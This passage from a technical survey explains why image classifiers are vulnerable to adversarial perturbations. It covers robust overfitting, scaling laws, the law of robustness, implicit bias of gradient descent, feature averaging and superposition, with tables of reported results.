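In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the training program reduced the size of its weight updates after 100 passes through the training set and again after 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for a ResNet-18, a smaller standard design. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving even after the network fits its training set.

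The table converts the robust test errors that Rice and colleagues measured into accuracies. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Perturbation limit | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | L2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
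| CIFAR-100 | L2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The drop ranges from about one percentage point to more than 30. The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set.

Stopping training early worked surprisingly well. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10. This was about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

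They also tried weight penalties, several ways of altering the training images, more gradual changes in the size of the updates, and networks of different sizes. None of these worked better than stopping training early. The only method that sometimes did was adding unlabelled images, and its results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

The theorem for two Gaussian classes predicts a gap when data is scarce. It does not predict that further training will widen the gap, because it describes what any method can achieve with n examples and does not describe how a network changes during training.

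### More images, real and generated

Unlabelled images are much easier to collect than labelled ones, and they may be nearly as useful for robustness. In the Gaussian task, they help because one labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier, which can then label many more examples. The average of all these examples gives robust weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a model of this kind can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

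The approach also works on photographs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) added unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, which raised robust accuracy by 21.7%. This was over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated training images with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. They used no outside images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 percentage points above the previous best.

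A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 cannot add information about the world beyond what is in CIFAR-10, except through assumptions built into its design. Earlier networks had therefore not learned all they could from the original 50,000 images. That part of the shortfall must come from how the networks used their data, so a theorem about too little information cannot explain it.

### How far can scaling go?

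Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness improves with more data and larger networks. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, one version is

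loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

The formula helped them choose better combinations of network and dataset size. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with an earlier record of 71.07%. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

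To find out why it might level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% of these correctly. If people got all the other test images right, overall human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the 2,629 attacked images invalid, because they had become ambiguous or clearly showed something other than their original class. These images are not adversarial examples, so the usual 8/255 limit makes robust networks look somewhat worse than they are. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

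The match between the two figures near 90% could be a coincidence. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks in the study, and the human figure comes from three people. The attack also targeted only the network, and people might do worse against perturbations designed for them. Still, people did much better than the network on the images it got wrong, so invalid images account for only part of its errors.

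Progress since then has been modest. In July 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, the leaderboard that Bunzel surveyed, was still 75.28% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it was 62.12%. The ImageNet network classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best standard network. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so these figures leave out later results published elsewhere.

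Both leading entries use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. The method adds a step before each non-linear function to replace a feature's value with its average whenever the two are close. This blocks small changes that an attacker could otherwise build up. The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and scores 1.57 percentage points higher, so scaling is not the only way to improve robustness.

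### The law of robustness

Larger networks tend to be more robust after adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke offer a mathematical reason in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Fitting n training examples usually takes about n adjustable weights, but they prove that fitting them smoothly can take about nd weights, where d is the number of values in each input.

The Lipschitz constant L measures a function's smoothness. It is the most that the function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose a classifier with Lipschitz constant L gives an image a score of +1 and changes its answer when the score reaches 0. A perturbation of length δ can lower the score by at most Lδ, so the classifier is robust on this image to every perturbation shorter than 1/L.

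The theorem has three assumptions:

- The function has p weights, none of them enormous, and its output changes only gradually as the weights change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. Any function with a Lipschitz constant of L differs from its average by t or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.
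- The labels contain noise, so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² > 0.

If the function fits the training labels with an average squared error of σ² − ε or less, then with high probability L is at least about

(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The ε here measures how far the training error falls below the noise level, and has nothing to do with a perturbation limit.

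For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. If the theorem's assumptions held, the lower limit on L would be about 55 times as high for a network with 50,000 weights as for one with 154 million.

The argument starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are +1 or −1 at random. Isoperimetry makes the function's output nearly the same for almost all inputs, so it cannot be close to +1 on a large share of them and close to −1 on another large share. The smaller of these shares is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them matches the labels is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

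The result is close to the best possible. We can store every training input and its label with about n(d + 1) numbers, then place a smooth bump of the right height around each input. If the inputs are far enough apart, the function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant.

### Does the law apply to real networks?

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published adversarial training results on MNIST, but call the comparison highly speculative. They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because images of digits vary in fewer ways than arbitrary 784-pixel images. The law then suggests that a robust network needs between one million and ten million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, a similar estimate gives 10 billion to 100 billion weights,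 while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion.

The comparison is inexact because the theorem uses the L2 norm and the training error, while the experiments used L∞ attacks and test images. It is also unclear how much noise real labels contain, and without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly.

The noise assumption connects the law to other findings. In Nakkiran's task with black and white images, a network was robust until it began to fit the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can avoid the law's conclusion, because a network does not have to be steep if its training stops before it fits the noise. They see the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments as support for this.

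The requirement of nd weights also depends on how strongly the inputs concentrate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without isoperimetry. Peter (2026) explains in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that, without that assumption, the lower limit on L for inputs in a bounded region is only about √(n/p), with no factor of d. Peter also proves a version for inputs with a weaker kind of concentration, which gives the original limit when p is not too large compared with n. For larger networks, it guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about n√d weights, which for CIFAR-10 would be about 2.8 million.

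Even where the law holds, a network with enough weights may still not be robust. Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays fragile at every size, while another becomes robust once it has about nd weights. Adversarial training can also make one network much more robust than another of the same size trained on the same images, even though the law gives both the same lower limit.

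A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a network is fragile. The law shows that small networks cannot both fit noisy labels and be smooth everywhere, but it does not establish whether ordinary photographs lie near the places where the network's output changes steeply.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training may not produce a robust classifier if no practical method can find the right weights. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) consider four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. They argue against a shortage of data as the explanation and prove that computation can be the obstacle.

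Their argument about data assumes a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. A learner could test every candidate against all allowed perturbations of the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. A bad candidate is very unlikely to do well on many examples by luck, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues there are essentially 2^d candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough, and neither d nor √d is prohibitively large.

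For d = 3,072, however, the learner would have to test 2³⁰⁷² candidates, which no computer could do. Schmidt and colleagues' task has a shortcut, because averaging the examples works well. Bubeck and colleagues therefore constructed a task without such a shortcut.

In their task, the inputs look like normally distributed noise in most directions. In a few hidden directions, the two classes form well-separated groups, so a classifier that used these directions would resist large perturbations. But the groups match the noise on many simple statistics, which makes the directions very hard to detect. An algorithm can still quickly learn a simple linear classifier that tells the classes apart when the inputs are not attacked.

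The proof covers algorithms that learn from the data only through approximate averages, such as gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over many examples. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the number of averages any such algorithm needs to become robust, even to small perturbations, grows exponentially with d. A learner with unlimited computing time could become robust from a number of examples that grows only as a power of d, so the examples contain enough information.

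Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. The robust classifier in their task can tolerate perturbations about as large as the inputs. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can find this classifier, including algorithms that do not rely on averages.

Both tasks were designed to make the robust rule hard to find, and there is no evidence that it is similarly hard to find for photographs. Adversarial training already finds networks that resist most attacks on CIFAR-10, so computational hardness could at most explain the errors that remain. It does not explain why standard networks have almost no robustness, because standard training does not search for a robust classifier.

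## Untrained networks, and what gradient descent adds

Standard training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. Either stage could make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, so theorists have studied them separately. Even before training, a small perturbation of the input can change a network's answer.

### Networks with random weights

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that untrained ReLU networks have adversarial examples when each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, weights drawn from a normal distribution, and a single output whose sign is the network's answer. For any fixed input x with d values, if d is large, an attacker can change the sign for almost every choice of weights by following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√d,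 ignoring logarithmic factors.

The impossibility theorems for spheres and cubes apply to every classifier, but only if the data are suitably spread out. The theorem for random networks makes no assumption about the data, so it also covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists. But a random network has no skill at any task, so the theorem is only about how easily its answers change.

Two papers from 2021 relaxed the condition on width. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random networks with a single hidden layer. With ReLU neurons, the result requires at least a constant times d·log²d neurons in that layer and holds up to a limit that grows faster than any power of d. With smooth neurons, it also holds for narrower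 layers.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, whose widths can increase or decrease from one layer to the next. The narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so taken literally the theorem covers only enormously wide networks.

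Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network may compute an almost constant function, and then no small perturbation changes its sign.

Experiments suggest that the effect does not need enormous networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, and with more than 50 input values and 50 neurons, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input they sampled. This is not very impressive for the smallest inputs, because they allowed such long steps. More tellingly, the average step needed stayed about the same as the number of input values increased, even though the input vectors became longer.

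Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, in a convolutional network with random weights, one gradient step of bounded length on the input changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. An earlier theorem by Daniely allowed networks of any width, but its perturbations were longer and it gave no method for finding them.

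The 2026 theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth neurons. ReLU is not smooth, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU networks. The number of channels, meaning the values stored at each position, must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions and must not grow too much from one layer to the next. Many practical designs may not meet these conditions, because a colour photograph has only three channels and networks often expand them to 64 or more in the first layer.

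### Why one short step is enough

The proof is easiest to follow for one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) · [ a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x) ].

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Each wᵢ has d random entries with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. Suppose the input has length √d, so its entries are typically around 1 in size. The argument uses three facts.

Each wᵢ·x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The m terms have random signs, so they largely cancel, and their sum is only about √m in size. Dividing by √m gives an output with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

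The gradient is also of order one. It is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, divided by √m. About half the neurons are active, and their weights point in nearly unrelated directions, so the gradient's length is also about 0.7.

The gradient hardly changes near x. A step of length 1 in a direction unrelated to wᵢ changes wᵢ·x by only about 1/√d, and few neurons have an input close enough to zero for this to switch them on or off. The hard part of the proof is to show that no step of the same length, however well chosen, switches enough neurons to change the gradient much.

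Within this region the network is almost linear, so a step along the gradient changes the output by 0.7 times the step's length. Bubeck and colleagues present this as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument.

For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the input has a length of about 55. A step of length 1 in an unrelated direction changes each neuron's input by about 0.018 and switches roughly 0.6% of the neurons. The step needed to change the output's sign is the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient. In a wide network, this step is less than 0.67 (1.2% of the input's length) for half of all inputs and less than 2 (3.6%) for about 95% of them.

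Only the ratio matters, because multiplying the input by a constant multiplies this network's output by the same constant. A CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values are all 0.5 has a length of 27.7, and 1/√d of that is 0.5, which happens to equal a common L2 limit for that dataset.

However, random weights do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with separately drawn weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a step that changes one network's answer usually has little effect on the other's.

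### Training favours small weights

Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not automatically apply to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs. Durgule's measurements suggest that standard networks are linear enough for the first step of an attack, and this first step usually fooled them.

Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a norm of 28, so ‖x‖/√d, the distance scale predicted for random weights, was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial example a few units away, so training had not moved the boundary far beyond that scale.

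Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and implicit bias is a training method's tendency to find some of them rather than others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can lead to fragile networks even when robust ones fit the data equally well. Their proof covers two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

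Earlier theorems by other researchers describe where gradient flow leads. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by making its scores larger. The weights therefore grow forever, but their proportions settle down. With θ for all the weights together, the proportions approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

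minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Training thus tends to find networks that reach the required scores with small weights, though not necessarily the smallest. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so we might expect this tendency to make networks robust.

Vardi and colleagues give a simple example of why it may not. Their training set has d examples, half in each class, and each example has a single non-zero value, √d, in a different position. Two networks classify them all correctly, and both have one neuron per example, pointing towards that example.

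- In the first network, each neuron subtracts a threshold of 1, so it stays well below zero on the other examples. Its output is max(0, 2xᵢ·x/d − 1).
- In the second network, the neurons have no threshold and half the weights. Each neuron's output is max(0, xᵢ·x/d), so its input on every other example is exactly zero.

The second network has smaller weights but gives each training example the same score as the first network does. However, even a tiny perturbation in the right direction activates any of its neurons. An attacker can start from a positive example and add a little of every negative example. Each of the d/2 negative neurons then lowers the score slightly, and a perturbation of length 2√2, or about 2.8, takes the score from +1 to −1. Changing the sign of the first network's score needs a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is about 27.7 for d = 3,072.

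The theorem applies to every network that gradient flow can converge to, rather than to these two hand-built networks. Suppose the m training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and neither class is too small. Then a single perturbation of length of order √(d/m), added to inputs in one class and subtracted from inputs in the other, changes the network's classification of all of them. A network exists that resists perturbations of length proportional to √d, but adding neurons does not help gradient flow find it.

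The theorem holds only for training sets of at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) examples, where p is the largest absolute dot product between two training inputs. For d = 3,072, that is 1,024 examples if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, but only about eight if they point in random directions.

Vardi and colleagues went further in experiments, training networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with the input dimension d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the answer on every example whose score was close to the lowest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

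### Networks that generalise and are still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data that a network can learn properly. The inputs form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. Up to a logarithmic factor, about k training examples are enough to include some from every cluster.

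Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But if both classes have a fair share of the clusters, a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes the network's classification of nearly all new inputs, although a different network exists that resists perturbations of length up to √d/8.

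The fragility arises in four steps:

1. Gradient flow makes each neuron's weights a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. Examples from the class that the neuron supports count positively, and the others count negatively.
2. The clusters in the data all receive similar total weight. Together, the neurons that support a class therefore respond to all of its clusters.
3. An input from one cluster gets its score almost entirely from that cluster's direction, because the other centres are nearly perpendicular to it. But the score still changes if the input moves in any of the other k − 1 directions.
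4. An attacker moves the input a little in all k directions at once, away from the centres of its own class and towards those of the other class. The effect on the score grows in proportion to k, while the length of the perturbation grows only in proportion to √k.

This resembles the way many small pixel changes add up in a linear classifier, with clusters in place of pixels.

We can calculate the effect for a network with two neurons, one for each class. Each neuron adds up the centres of its class and divides by d. Suppose the centres are exactly perpendicular, half belong to each class, and the input is at the centre of a positive cluster. The input's score is 1. If the attacker subtracts t times every positive centre and adds t times every negative one, the score falls to 1 − kt. It reaches zero at t = 1/k, when the perturbation has length √(d/k).

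The table compares this with a network that, like the first network above, has a separate thresholded neuron for each cluster. To change that network's answer, an attacker has to move the input halfway to a cluster of the other class. The lengths in the table are for d = 3,072.

| Clusters | Two averaging neurons | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 39.2 |

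The centres are equally far apart in every row, so the classes are no harder to separate as the number of clusters grows. The first network becomes more fragile only because of the averaging. Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier would also be robust here if the clusters were tight, so the fragility comes from the way gradient flow fits the data.

The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, so it works on every network that gradient flow can converge to. This mechanism therefore predicts that adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the random-weights explanation does not. The perturbation's direction, the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, predicts the class well, so it is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. The theorem adds a reason why a network would rely on this feature even though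 the separate cluster directions are more robust and predict the class just as well.

### Averaging features during training

The results of Vardi and Frei describe networks in the limit of infinite training time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent with finite steps on similar clusters. It proves that when the weights start very small and only the first layer is trained, every neuron soon comes close to an average of the cluster centres of the class it supports. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, but perturbations with length of order √(d/k) almost always make it misclassify.

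If the training labels identify the cluster as well as the class, gradient descent instead learns a separate direction for each cluster. Grouping the clusters back into two classes then gives a classifier that resists perturbations of order √d in length, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters correctly but is fragile, because each neuron mixes its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in the same class. Gradient descent does not converge to that network. Its implicit bias leads to a fragile solution when training uses two labels and to a robust one when it uses k labels.

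### Directions that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that networks can also be fragile because training leaves part of their weights unchanged. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

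The network therefore remains sensitive in directions that contain no information about the task. Melamed and colleagues proved that, for an input in the subspace, the gradient in the perpendicular directions very probably has a length of at least

√( ½ × share of neurons that are active × share of dimensions outside the subspace ).

If half the neurons are active and nearly all dimensions lie outside the data manifold, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold has a length of at least about 0.5. In an untrained network, the whole gradient has a length of about 0.7. For flat manifolds, the lower bound of 0.5 partly proves Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, in which networks are steep perpendicular to the data manifold.

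A steep gradient does not guarantee a nearby adversarial example, so they also proved that one exists. That theorem requires far more dimensions outside the subspace than neurons. With 3,072 input values, it can cover networks of no more than eight neurons.

Training also makes this attack harder in one respect, because it raises the scores of the training examples. At a score of 5, the loss is below 0.01. If the perpendicular gradient is about 0.7, changing the sign of that score takes a step of about 7, compared with about 1 in an untrained network. Leftover random weights are therefore most dangerous for inputs with low scores.

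Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. Reducing the weights' typical initial size from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) shrinks the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d, so an attack needs a perturbation about as long as the input. Weight decay with step size η and penalty λ multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and fitting the data never increases them again.

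In a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer improved robustness to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the digits. They had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions.

Smaller initial weights would not prevent feature averaging either, since Li and colleagues' proof starts with very small weights. Averaging happens in the directions that the data do occupy. The two mechanisms also differ in whether attacks transfer between networks. The leftover weights are different in every network, so attacks that use them should work on only one, like the "bugs" Nakkiran constructed.

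Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images and 216 directions for 95%. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training does adjust the weights in those directions, perhaps slowly.

Ordinary weight decay may already remove much of the random weight left over from initialisation. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, both common values, the perpendicular weights shrink to the level Melamed and colleagues recommend after about 87,000 steps. With batches of 128, that is about 220 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, a normal amount of training. Networks trained with weight decay are still fragile, so leftover random weights are unlikely to be the main cause of fragility on photographs.

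### From one hidden layer to practical networks

Li and colleagues tested feature averaging on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one group and the last five into another. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a small network like the one in their theorem. When they trained this small network on the two group labels, its neurons lined up about equally with all five classes in their group. When they trained it on the ten original labels, each neuron lined up mainly with its own class.

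This agrees with the theorem, but the test was favourable because the earlier layers had already turned each photograph into features that separate the classes well, which is close to the theorem's assumption about clusters. The test does not show that the earlier layers, which receive the attacker's pixels, also average features.

They also trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch, using either two labels or ten, and tested both on the two-group task. On CIFAR-10 and on odd and even MNIST digits, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust as the L2 limit increased. Li, Fan and colleagues found instead that adding classes made MNIST networks easier to attack, but they counted any wrong class as a success. In the two-group task, the attack had to push the image into the other group.

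The improvement may come from less averaging, or from the extra information in ten labels, which may lead a network to learn entirely different features. The improvement is limited, though. Standard CIFAR-10 networks already train with ten labels, and their robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit is still about zero.

The attack sizes do not match well either. In the two-neuron example, the shortest successful attack is 1/√k of the input's length, which is 32% for ten clusters. An L2 limit of 0.5 is about 1.8% of the length of an image whose pixel values are all 0.5. To make a network that fragile, averaging would have to combine about 3,000 perpendicular clusters, as many as the image has pixel values. Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks may combine many small, local features in a more complicated way, which could supply the missing directions, but their theorem does not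 cover this.

The theorems also assume far more dimensions than clusters. For 3,072 input values and perpendicular clusters with a radius of about 1, the theorem by Frei and colleagues covers at most nine clusters. Li and colleagues require d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which would be ten billion for ten clusters if the unspecified constant were 1. Their experiment with ten artificial clusters in 3,072 dimensions still showed clear averaging, so the proofs probably require more dimensions than the effect does.

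The proofs show that standard training can fail to find a robust network that fits the data, generalises and is small enough to write down. They do not show that gradient descent always fails to find one. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, often on the same images and architecture, and finds much more robust weights.

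## Networks that store more features than they have neurons

Feature averaging makes a network fragile by merging several patterns in one neuron. When a network has more patterns to store than neurons, it may also keep the patterns separate but give them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that attackers can exploit these overlaps.

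### Overlapping directions

A feature here is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space and that the layer adds the directions of all the features present. The next layer reads a feature's strength from how far the point lies along that feature's direction.

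Features in perpendicular directions do not affect each other's readings, but n dimensions have room for only n perpendicular directions. They have room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If feature j has strength aⱼ and a direction vⱼ of length 1, the reading of feature i is

aᵢ + the sum of aⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features j.

Storing more features than neurons, known as superposition, makes the features interfere with one another. Suppose a layer with 100 neurons stores 400 features in random directions. Any two directions overlap by about 0.08 on average, ignoring the sign. If five other features are present with a strength of 1, their interference with a given feature is typically about 0.22, which a neuron can filter out by not responding to weak inputs. If all 399 others were present, the interference would be about 2, twice the strength of the feature itself. Superposition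 therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

An attacker can produce combinations of features that real images do not contain. Suppose the attacker changes each of the other 399 features by only 0.03, choosing each change's sign to match that feature's overlap. If the overlaps average 0.08 in size, the reading shifts by 399 × 0.03 × 0.08, or nearly 1. With random signs, it would typically shift by 0.06. The small changes add up, as they do in a linear classifier.

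In a single layer, the effect is moderate. The most efficient attack moves the reading √(1 + 399/100) ≈ 2.2 times as far as a change of the same length to the feature alone. Moving it ten times as far would take about 99 features per neuron. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that errors can accumulate from layer to layer. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately, which may not be possible by changing pixels.

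### A toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x and then reconstruct it. The compressed list is Wx, and the reconstruction is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. In one example, the network had two neurons for five features of different importance. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

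They then attacked networks trained at different levels of sparsity, limiting each perturbation's L2 norm to 10% of the average input's norm. Gradient attacks often failed because most ReLU outputs were zero, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weight matrix W and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per neuron.

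More training data would not remove this weakness, because overfitting does not cause it. Even with unlimited data, the network that best reconstructs sparse features still uses superposition. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 neurons and 30 levels of sparsity. With the original type of attack, the correlation between features per neuron and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per neuron, but it dropped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs. The arrangement of the features therefore matters as well as their number.

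Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide this effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs activate fewer neurons for an attacker to exploit.

### Changing the number of neurons

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition in a different way. Their inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore work out the true class of any input, even after an attacker has changed it. The network has to pass the evidence through a narrow layer.

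When this layer had as many neurons as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the true class. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.2 as the layer became more crowded.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
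| 5 neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

On this task, crowding many classes into few neurons makes a network less robust. Any added difficulty from having more classes does not explain the results, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes and five neurons but only 11.1% with eight classes and two neurons.

The best perturbation for raising the score of class t above that of class s points in the direction Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), where Wₑ maps the input to the narrow layer and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Projected gradient descent found perturbations whose cosine similarity to this direction was 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which would be true even if no features overlapped.

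Two networks have the same best attacks if the angles between their features are the same, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. When the features in the data were independent, separately trained networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Superposition can therefore explain both perturbations that fool many networks and those that fool only one.

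### Tests on image classifiers

Superposition is hard to measure in a real image classifier because nobody has a complete list of the features. Gorton and Lewis estimated it with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's outputs from a large set of learned features but use only a few at a time. Reconstruction should be harder when more features overlap.

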